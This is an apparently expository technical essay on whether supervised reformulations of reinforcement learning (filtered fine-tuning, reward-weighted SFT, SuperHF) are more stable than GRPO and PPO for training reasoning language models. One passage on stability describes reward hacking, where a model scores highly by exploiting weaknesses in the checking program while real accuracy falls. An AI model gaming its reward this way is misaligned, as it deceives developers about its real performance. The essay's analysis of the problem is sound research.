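# Whether Supervised Reformulations of Reinforcement Learning Inherit the Stability of Supervised Training in Language Models

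## How rewards train a reasoning model, and what stability means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. On a hard problem, these steps can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train such models in two ways, usually one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, and developers score the attempts and train the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

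Reinforcement learning has a reputation for instability. Runs collapse, progress is noisy, and models sometimes score well in ways nobody intended. Some researchers therefore propose using the reward scores as labels, filters or weights in an ordinary supervised loss, arguing that supervised training is the more mature technology. Whether its stability carries over depends on how much the two kinds of training differ and on what "stable" means, since people use the word for at least four separate things.

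In mathematics and programming, a short program can score a model's responses. In *Lecture 5* of his online course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs tests. A score of this kind, usually 1 or 0, is called a verifiable reward. The older practice of RL from human feedback instead uses a second neural network, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer.

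### The two training rules

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$, $|y|$ the number of tokens in $y$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The model acts as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

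SFT needs a fixed collection $D$ of prompts paired with approved responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, define its loss as the average negative log-probability of those responses. Written out by token, this is the familiar cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

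The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The approved next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gives it a probability of 0.99. Every token in the response has its own target, which stays the same however the model changes.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. With $P$ for the collection of prompts and $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$, the objective is

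$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is just the model's success rate. The responses now come from the model itself, and this creates a technical difficulty. The checking program does not depend on $\theta$ at all, so nobody can differentiate through it. The parameters enter only through the probabilities of the responses. A standard identity gets around this. For one prompt, $J$ is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting gives

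$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

with the average running over the same prompts and sampled responses as in $J$. This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which underlies nearly all the policy-gradient methods now in use on language models. To estimate it, sample some responses, score them, and average the bracketed quantity.

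The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. SFT and reinforcement learning both use this term, but they differ in where the response comes from and what number multiplies it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares a family of methods by this multiplier, which it calls the "gradient coefficient" and defines for each token. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in reinforcement learning it varies with the reward and can be negative, in which case the update makes the response less likely.

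### Eight rollouts of one problem

Suppose that during training a model samples eight complete responses, called rollouts, to one mathematics problem. Two reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The methods below differ in the weight they put on each rollout's log-probability gradient.

Plain REINFORCE weights each rollout by its reward. The two correct rollouts get a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0, so the update is the same as supervised training on the two correct rollouts alone. This update is right on average but noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage, as the weight. The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than expected.

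Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected policy gradient. Han and Hu (2026) go through the proof in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, whatever the parameters, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses is zero. Multiplying that average by a constant baseline also gives zero. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the response it applies to.

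The leave-one-out baseline meets that condition. It compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group of $G$:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

For a correct rollout, the other seven contain one success, so the baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is $1-0.143=+0.857$. For a wrong rollout, the other seven contain two successes, so the advantage is $0-0.286=-0.286$. The positive and negative weights balance, since two times 0.857 and six times 0.286 both come to 1.71. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for using this estimator in language-model training in *Back to Basics*. Using the plain group average of 0.25 as the baseline breaks the independence condition, because the average includes each rollout's own reward, but the effect is slight. Han and Hu show that this multiplies the leave-one-out gradient by $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8, which a slightly larger learning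 rate would undo.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the best-known method of this group, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group average and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. A correct rollout gets $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and a wrong one $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$.

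| Method | Weight on each of the 2 correct rollouts | Weight on each of the 6 wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | +1 | 0 |
| Group average as baseline | +0.750 | −0.250 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

All four methods then average over the eight rollouts. GRPO in its original form also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens.

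On this one problem, GRPO and leave-one-out differ only in step size. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing the leave-one-out advantages by their own standard deviation gives exactly the GRPO advantages. The ratio between the two methods' weights varies across problems. GRPO's weights are 1.75 times the leave-one-out weights when four of eight rollouts succeed, 2.02 times when two do, and 2.65 times when one does. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the general pattern. With success rate $p$, the size of GRPO's expected gradient scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whereas without the division by the standard deviation it would scale with $p(1-p)$.

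If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. According to Lambert, many developers test problems beforehand and keep those with pass rates of roughly 20 to 80 per cent, and some discard groups with uniform results during training and sample replacements.

At least in its formulas and code, reinforcement learning looks a lot like supervised learning. The loss in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) is the negative log-likelihood of each rollout multiplied by its leave-one-out advantage, with the advantage held constant during differentiation. Setting the advantage to 1 and replacing the rollouts with approved solutions gives the SFT loss. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) rewrites GRPO with 0/1 rewards as a contrastive loss, which raises the probability of some samples relative to others,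 with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### Old rollouts, ratios and clipping

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the rollouts come from the current model, but in practice they often don't. Generating long responses is slow, so developers take a large batch of rollouts and use it for several updates in turn. After the first update, the remaining rollouts are stale, because an earlier version of the model generated them. A second mismatch arises because training systems usually generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

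The correction for both is the importance ratio, the current model's probability divided by that of the model which did the sampling:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Multiplying by this ratio gives more weight to tokens that the current model would produce more often than the old one did. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If every token's ratio is 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of about 21,000. As Han and Hu point out, a few responses with huge ratios can then dominate a batch. Most methods therefore apply the ratios token by token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Qwen team at Alibaba, shows that this is a first-order approximation to the true objective, which holds while the current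 model stays close to the one that did the sampling.

Clipping is a way of keeping it close. GRPO borrows the device from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's ratio, and the clip function holds it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and maximises the result. Take $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 0.50 at sampling. If it belongs to a correct rollout, the update pushes its probability up until it passes 0.60, and then the token's reward term stops contributing to the gradient. If it belongs to a wrong rollout, the push downwards stops below 0.40. Clipping limits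 how much the model can change on the strength of one batch, at the price of some bias.

The last term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, often from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model towards it. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$. Lambert reports that developers who train on single-turn mathematics now usually set $\beta$ to zero, though the penalty is coming back in long tasks where the model uses tools.

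### What ordinary supervised learning does not have to deal with

In a textbook supervised problem someone else supplies the examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own, so their usefulness depends on how good the model already is. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a given problem 25% of the time will fail every attempt in about 10% of groups. A model that solves it 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. An SFT dataset can include a worked solution even if the model could not have found it.

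The data also change as the model learns. In the example, once the model is updated, the next eight rollouts come from the new policy. This creates a feedback loop that training on a fixed dataset lacks. If a bad RL update makes the model repetitive or narrow, the next batch of rollouts will be too, and the model has to recover by learning from them. After a bad SFT update, the next batch can correct the model because the dataset hasn't changed.

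The reward also doesn't indicate which tokens were right. Han and Hu model this by giving every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score of the whole response. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage. Suppose one of the six wrong rollouts reasons correctly for 900 tokens and makes a mistake at the 901st. All of its tokens get the weight of −0.58, including the 900 good ones. Good steps occur more often in successful attempts, so training favors them on average, but only over many rollouts.

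Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes process reward models, which give finer feedback by scoring each step of a solution separately. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO gave better results with step-level scores than with a single score per response. But a process reward model needs labels for individual steps, and it is itself a learned model whose scores can be wrong. A verifiable reward doesn't depend on a learned model, but its feedback is less detailed.

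### Four things called stability

Zheng and colleagues give an unusually explicit definition of stable training. Performance must improve steadily on both the training reward and benchmarks, and the model's internal state must change "smoothly and without abrupt shifts". The definition is a useful reference point because it is based on things one can plot. However, it combines properties that can occur without each other, and it leaves out gradient noise.

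Most engineers who call a run unstable mean training collapse, a lasting fall in reward or accuracy, often with exploding gradients. The evidence is in the training curves, and two diagnostics help to read them. One is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_{w}\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. When entropy falls close to zero the model gives nearly the same response every time, and it stops exploring. That is entropy collapse. The other diagnostic is the KL divergence between the generating software's probabilities and the training software's, which often jumps when a run fails. Zheng and colleagues tracked both while training a model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. When they left out the importance ratio that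 corrects for the two pieces of software, the run collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply. When they kept that correction but divided each response's loss by its length, training stayed stable and the model ended up with lower benchmark scores. Freedom from collapse is thus no guarantee of a good model.

Gradient variance is a different matter. To measure it, one would freeze the model, draw many batches of rollouts, compute the gradient from each, and look at the spread. The eight-rollout example shows where the spread comes from. With a true success rate of one quarter, two successes is only the average outcome. In a group with one success, GRPO gives the correct rollout a weight of 2.65, and in a group with three it gives each of them 1.29, though the model and the problem are the same. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this complaint about group methods in general,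 that a baseline from so few samples is itself noisy. *Look Back* (2026) puts an exact price on it. Compared with a baseline that equals the true expected reward, leave-one-out adds

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)\,S+gg^{\top}}{G(G-1)}$$

to the covariance of the gradient estimate, where $g$ is the true gradient and $S$ the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ multiplied by its own transpose. For eight rollouts the denominator is 56. For four it is 12, so halving the group makes this extra noise nearly five times as large.

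A noisier gradient does not always make training worse, and it may not make a collapse more likely. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO while varying a setting that trades variance against bias, and the version with the most variance and the least bias earned the highest reward. They argue that destructively large updates are rare because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The experiment used a learned reward for helpful and harmless dialogue, so the result may not carry over to reasoning tasks with much longer responses.

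Some people also count resistance to reward hacking as part of stability. A model hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the checking program. The training curve may look perfect while this happens, with the reward climbing and no sign of divergence. Detecting it requires a second measure that the training does not optimise, such as accuracy on separate problems with a stricter checker, as well as reading what the model wrote. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs on one or a few GPUs, reports a case in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Lambert thinks mathematics and code largely avoid this problem because their rewards are unambiguous. That seems right for a problem with a single numerical answer, but less certain for a program that has to pass a handful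 of tests.

Finally, stability can mean predictability, or whether the same recipe gives about the same result each time. The direct way to measure this is to repeat a run with different random seeds, settings or starting models and compare the final scores. Zheng and colleagues prepared three starting models, each from the solutions of a different stronger model, trained them with one stable recipe, and found comparable final performance. This is encouraging, although it tests sensitivity to the starting data and not to random seeds.

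Comparing final scores requires deciding which score. The simplest is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and with $c$ correct answers among $n$ attempts the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The model in the example has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 0.79, and training can change one without changing the other. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes among a model's answers but did not improve pass@k. This suggests that the training made correct answers the model could already produce more frequent, without adding new ones. A training recipe could reach the same pass@1 on every run and still narrow the range of problems the model can solve at all.

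The size of the test also matters. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he enlarged it from 36 samples to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500, so two identical models could easily score several points apart on the smaller test.

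## The case that supervised learning's stability carries over

The argument for supervised reformulations starts from engineers' decades of experience with cross-entropy loss, which both pretraining and SFT minimise. Reinforcement learning on language models is much younger. If rewards can enter the cross-entropy loss as labels or weights, that experience should carry over.

The argument that supervised learning's stability carries over makes four claims: cross-entropy has a fixed target and a bounded gradient, long practice and good software support it, its results are easier to predict than RL's, and rewards can be added without losing these advantages. One can accept the first three, which concern ordinary supervised training, and still doubt that they hold once the model generates its own data.

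### A fixed target and a gradient of limited size

At each position in a response, the model computes a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ with respect to a score is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_w}=\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})-\mathbb{1}[w=y_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the approved token and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the approved token a probability of 0.9, the derivative for that token is −0.1. The derivative's magnitude never exceeds 1, and it shrinks as the prediction improves. The loss also cannot fall below zero, so training cannot keep lowering it indefinitely.

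A policy gradient multiplies the same expression by the advantage, which can be negative. In the earlier example, GRPO gave a wrong rollout a weight of −0.58. With that weight, the size of the derivative is 0.058 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.574 for a token with a probability of 0.01. The push therefore gets stronger as the token gets rarer, and the logarithm has no lower bound. Sampling from the current model limits the damage, because tokens the model no longer produces stop appearing in its rollouts. Stale rollouts can keep them in the batch, which is one reason for clipping.

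The bound applies only to the scores. Backpropagation through the network's layers can still enlarge the gradient, and large supervised runs sometimes have sudden spikes in loss.

Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), draws the contrast more generally. Supervised training tends to behave well and has reasonable guarantees of reaching a local minimum. In reinforcement learning, both the situations an agent meets and the values it is trying to predict change as its policy improves.

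Changing values are a problem for value-based methods, which train a network $Q_\theta(x,a)$ to predict the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $x$. The training target in Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, is

$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(x_{t+1},a')$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The network's own prediction is part of its target.

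A simple example shows how this can diverge. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts a value of $w$ for one situation and $2w$ for another. The first situation always leads to the second, and there is no reward, so the correct weight is $w=0$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target for the first situation is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$. The error is therefore $0.8w$, and with a step size of 0.1, each update on the first situation multiplies $w$ by 1.08. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its original size. Ordinary regression towards the correct value of zero would multiply $w$ by 0.9 each time, so the error would shrink towards zero.

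The problem is that the two predictions share a weight, so raising one also raises the other, which raises the target. A lookup table avoids this by storing each value separately, and repeated Bellman updates (the exact form of this rule) then converge. Lyle observes that the same properties that help a network generalise in supervised learning can make RL diverge.

In language model training, REINFORCE, leave-one-out and GRPO learn no value function. Their advantages come from scores the checking program gave, so a wrong prediction cannot feed back into its own target. This kind of divergence therefore can't explain why a GRPO run collapses, and any stability gained by replacing GRPO with a supervised loss can't come from removing it. PPO usually trains a value function, and it can have a milder form of the problem when it builds that function's targets partly from the function's own estimates.

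Training with a supervised loss on fresh rollouts still involves shifting data. Lyle also identifies "capacity loss", in which a network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets. It appears in RL agents and in networks, particularly small ones, that learn a sequence of supervised tasks on handwritten digits. A supervised loss evidently doesn't rule it out, though it is unclear whether it matters for large pretrained language models.

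### Bringing the reward in as a weight

The neatest argument that rewards can be mere weights starts from the RL objective itself. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, begin with expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the model could represent any distribution at all, the best one would be

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

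where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reference policy with its better responses scaled up. Maximising the RL objective is the same as minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$, which averages over the current model's responses and so needs fresh rollouts at every update. Mu and colleagues reverse the order and minimise $\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The average now runs over a distribution that never changes, and the whole thing reduces to SFT on the reference policy's responses, with each response's loss multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)/Z$.

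In the earlier example with eight rollouts, $\beta=0.5$ gives each correct rollout a weight of 2.85 and each wrong one 0.39. At $\beta=0.1$ the weights are 4.00 and 0.0002, which is practically filtered fine-tuning, where one samples responses, keeps those with a high reward and trains on them with the SFT loss. None of the weights is negative, and none can exceed 8 because they average 1 within the group, so the fixed target and limited gradient of supervised training both carry over.

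Reversing the KL divergence preserves the optimum only if the model can represent $p^*$ exactly. Otherwise, the two versions agree only near $p^*$. The reversal also gives no weight to responses that the reference policy never samples, however good they are. Mu and colleagues report results equal to or better than those of online RL on problems where the model can retry after a wrong answer. However, their implementation departs from the derivation by training only on the final turn of each attempt, because the full formula would also raise the probability of the failed answers that preceded a success.

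*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) arrives at the same reversed divergence. Weighted SFT has a target at every token, but a single number weights them all, so it provides no more information than GRPO about which step was wrong.

DRIFT samples its data once. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) analyses what happens when the model generates new data every $S$ gradient steps. Within each stage of $S$ steps, the target is fixed as the distribution of the rollouts, reweighted by their rewards. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to an answer with reward 1 and 0.75 to an answer with reward 0.2. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the better answer by five, so if the model fitted each stage's target perfectly, that answer's probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, then 0.89, then 0.98.

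They prove that for any fixed $S$ this converges to the best policy, provided the step size is small enough. Sampling less often can even speed up convergence. With $K$ possible actions and a starting probability $x$ for the best one, sampling at every step can leave the policy stuck for at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps, while a well-chosen $S$ needs on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three actions and $x=0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 steps compared with 460, ignoring constants. The proofs cover a single choice from a short list and use exact averages instead of samples. They therefore show that the moving target does not in principle prevent convergence, but they do not account for gradient noise.

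At $S=1$ the method is plain REINFORCE, which with 0/1 rewards amounts to SFT on the correct responses, as in the eight-rollout example. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves in general that the two have the same update direction. If the algorithm is identical, calling it supervised cannot make it more stable. Any added stability has to come from a change to the training, such as holding the data fixed for longer or dropping the negative weights.

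### Tools and track record

The engineering case is more modest and easier to defend. Wang and colleagues note that these methods can run on an inference engine, which generates rollouts and occasionally loads a new copy of the model, and a standard SFT engine for training. The RL set-up in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), by contrast, has a training controller, a separate framework for the tasks and their checkers, and a model server that must preserve the tokens and log-probabilities of every rollout.

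*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that separating rollout generation from training also reduces the compute needed for tuning. In online RL, trying a new learning rate means generating all the rollouts again, whereas with stored rollouts one can "infer once, train many". The paper considers the disadvantages of offline training less serious for language models, partly because RL usually starts from a model that SFT has already made strong. However, it trains its own model on the stored rollouts with an RL loss, so this advantage comes from storing the data and is also available to policy-gradient methods.

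A method can also use a well-understood loss without being well understood itself. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) called supervised learning well understood and RL brittle, hard to tune and sensitive to "seemingly innocuous implementation decisions". They trained a policy on every attempt, good or bad, as a correct example of how to earn the reward it got, and then asked the policy for a high reward. On simulated control tasks, the better of their two versions roughly matched or beat PPO but fell short of the best RL algorithms. But their method was also sensitive to details. Multiplying the requested reward into the network's layers worked clearly better than appending it to the input, and the method scored 238 on a lunar-landing task, compared with about 150 for a closely related method released at the same time.

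The best direct evidence for the optimists comes from dialogue. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, suspected that the reward model was the valuable part of RL from human feedback and that PPO was the source of its instability. They kept the former and replaced the latter, hoping to reduce reward hacking as well. For each prompt the model writes a batch of responses, for example 16, and the reward model picks the best. The language model then takes one training step on the loss

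$$\text{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The first term amounts to cross-entropy on the winning response, and the second keeps the model close to where it began. Then the cycle repeats with new responses.

In hyperparameter sweeps of 100 runs on 7-billion-parameter models, the loss exploded in 37% of PPO runs and in no SuperHF runs. Reward rose in 15.0% of PPO runs and 85.4% of SuperHF runs. Mukobi and colleagues had spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work acceptably, whereas SuperHF did well from its first implementation. When both methods started from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF also earned more reward than PPO on held-out prompts, as scored by a second reward model.

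The two methods differed greatly in how much tuning they needed, but with good settings they were about equally stable across 20 random seeds. SuperHF took about six times as long to train. Without the second KL term, the model earned its highest rewards but gave nearly the same response every time, so the supervised loss alone did not prevent a collapse in diversity.

SuperHF generates new data at every step, so its stability can't come from a fixed dataset. It also lacks PPO's value function, negative advantages and clipping, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered. The results might also differ in a comparison with GRPO using a verifiable reward. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) aims for the same stability on reasoning tasks by treating the reward as a label for the model to predict.

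### Predictable outcomes, and whether they limit capability

Predictability matters particularly to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of them argue that cross-entropy pulls a model's behaviour towards its training data, so if 99% of the examples show good behaviour, a capable model should behave well about 99% of the time on similar inputs. Developers could then forecast the model's behaviour by inspecting the data. In RL, they argue, the model instead moves towards whatever the scoring system overrates, and because it generates its own responses, it can reach errors that nobody thought to look for. They conclude that developers should stop using RL for alignment, pretrain on examples labelled as good or bad behaviour, and then ask the model for good behaviour.

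Critics answer that powerful capabilities may require RL, in which case avoiding it would mean not building powerful systems. They point to RL's success in mathematics. They also argue that for some tasks, such as founding a new kind of company, there can be no dataset of examples because nobody has done them before.

Defenders of the supervised approach reply that developers can turn whatever scoring system RL would have used into a classifier that labels behaviour "good enough" or "not good enough". They can then run the classifier over a large set of attempts, train the model on the labelled attempts and ask it for "good enough" behaviour. Defenders expect this to produce the same capabilities with fewer surprises. In the company example, they argue, RL would need a realistic simulation of the company's staff, customers and competitors, which nobody has either. They grant that some things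 are easier with RL but doubt that it is ever strictly necessary.

The recipe doesn't specify where the attempts come from. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, even 100,000 attempts will most likely yield no success to train on. The remedy is to train on easier problems, sample again from the improved model and repeat. This may well work, but nobody can inspect the later data before training starts, because the model hasn't produced them yet. On hard problems, the recipe therefore loses much of the predictability that made it appealing.

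Some of the evidence that RL is needed comes from comparing it with SFT that does not select the model's own attempts by reward, rather than with supervised methods that do. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that RL with verifiable rewards matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every domain tested. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves an extreme case for graph search. A model trained only on direct, error-free paths doesn't learn to backtrack, and its expected search time grows exponentially with the size parameter $K$, while the RL-trained model's grows linearly. Rollouts filtered by reward could include successful backtracking if the model sometimes backtracks.

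*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence by comparing GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, each sampling from the previous round's model, beat a single round by 3.2 percentage points on the test set, and GRPO scored another 7.7 points higher. Repeated sampling thus accounted for about 30% of GRPO's advantage over a single round. This estimate is very uncertain because the interval for the gain from extra rounds runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, and those rounds also added training steps. GRPO also used failed attempts, a higher learning rate and 300 data refreshes instead of three, so the remaining 70% does not measure the effect of the loss alone.

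### What each claim would have to show

Researchers could test whether a fixed target brings stability by holding the loss, rewards and prompts constant and varying how often the model generates new rollouts: every step, every ten steps, every hundred, or only once. If it does, then across many seeds, fewer runs should collapse as the data stay fixed for longer. Policy-gradient theory suggests that policy-gradient methods would instead become less stable, because stale rollouts make their approximations worse. Testing both kinds of loss over the same range would show whether they respond differently.

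Gradient stability can be tested by freezing a model and computing both updates from the same batches of rollouts. The supervised update can be the noisier of the two. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of success, and a success rate of 0.25. Weighting each rollout by its 0/1 reward and averaging over all rollouts gives a variance of 0.105 per rollout. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 cuts the variance to 0.047 without changing the expected gradient. Filtered fine-tuning often divides by the number of successes instead, which changes both the noise and the expected step, so a fair test would report both.

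To test the maturity claim, researchers would choose the ranges of settings in advance, give each method the same computing time for tuning, and count how many runs reach a set accuracy. SuperHF's sweep is a start, but the test would also need a verifiable reward, a current policy-gradient method and a larger model.

To test predictability, researchers would forecast accuracy, response length and the rate of unwanted behaviour before training, using only the first round of data. If the supervised method is more predictable, the forecasting errors should be smaller for it than for reinforcement learning, and should stay smaller after several rounds of sampling from its own improved versions.

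The hardest question to isolate is whether rewards can enter as labels without losing these properties. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) has a good design for this because it uses the same prompts, group size of four, batch size, optimiser and KL penalty for filtered fine-tuning and GRPO. Two differences remain, which are that filtered fine-tuning discards failed rollouts and uses a supervised update. A third set of runs, using GRPO with every negative advantage set to zero, could separate them. If those runs were as stable as filtered fine-tuning, the stability would come from ignoring failures, which a policy-gradient method can do just as easily.

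## The case that the instability comes from the problem, not the loss

When rewards are 0 or 1, plain REINFORCE ignores failures, just as filtered fine-tuning does. Sceptics of the supervised proposal argue from this overlap that a model training on its own reward-selected outputs is doing reinforcement learning, whatever developers call the loss. They attribute the difficulties to learning from self-generated data with a single score per response, which both approaches do.

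### Filtered fine-tuning as REINFORCE

For one prompt, let $p$ be the model's success rate. With a 0/1 reward, wrong responses drop out of the REINFORCE gradient, and what remains is an average over the correct ones:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;R=1\big]$$

The last average is the direction in which SFT on fresh, correct rollouts moves the model. Filtered fine-tuning therefore follows $\nabla J/p$, the gradient of $\log J$. This is the same direction as the policy gradient $\nabla J$, with a different step size.

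In the eight-rollout example, both methods give correct rollouts a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. REINFORCE divides by all eight rollouts, while filtered fine-tuning divides by the two it kept, so its step is four times as large. At a success rate of 1%, it would be about a hundred times as large. If developers pool the correct rollouts from all problems, this factor is the same for every problem, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels it. If they instead keep the same number of correct solutions for each problem, hard problems get more weight than they would under REINFORCE.

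The identity undermines the argument from a fixed target. On fresh rollouts, the average SFT loss over the correct responses equals

$$-\log p+H_{\text{correct}}$$

where $H_{\text{correct}}$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over correct responses. On a fixed dataset, a falling loss means a better fit to that dataset. Here the loss can also fall because the model has become less varied, with no gain in accuracy.

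Sampling noise alone can cause that narrowing. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem and uses two equally good methods, each half the time. Developers sample eight solutions, fit the model exactly to that mix, and repeat. Each round inherits the previous round's accidental imbalance, so the chance that two solutions use different methods shrinks on average by a factor of 7/8 per round, falling from 50% to about 13% after ten rounds. Training on a fixed dataset with four solutions of each kind would keep it at 50%. GRPO would too, because all eight rollouts succeed and every advantage is zero. The policy-gradient method is more stable here than repeated supervised fitting because subtracting a baseline removes an update that was pure noise. Real training takes smaller steps than an exact fit, which slows the drift.

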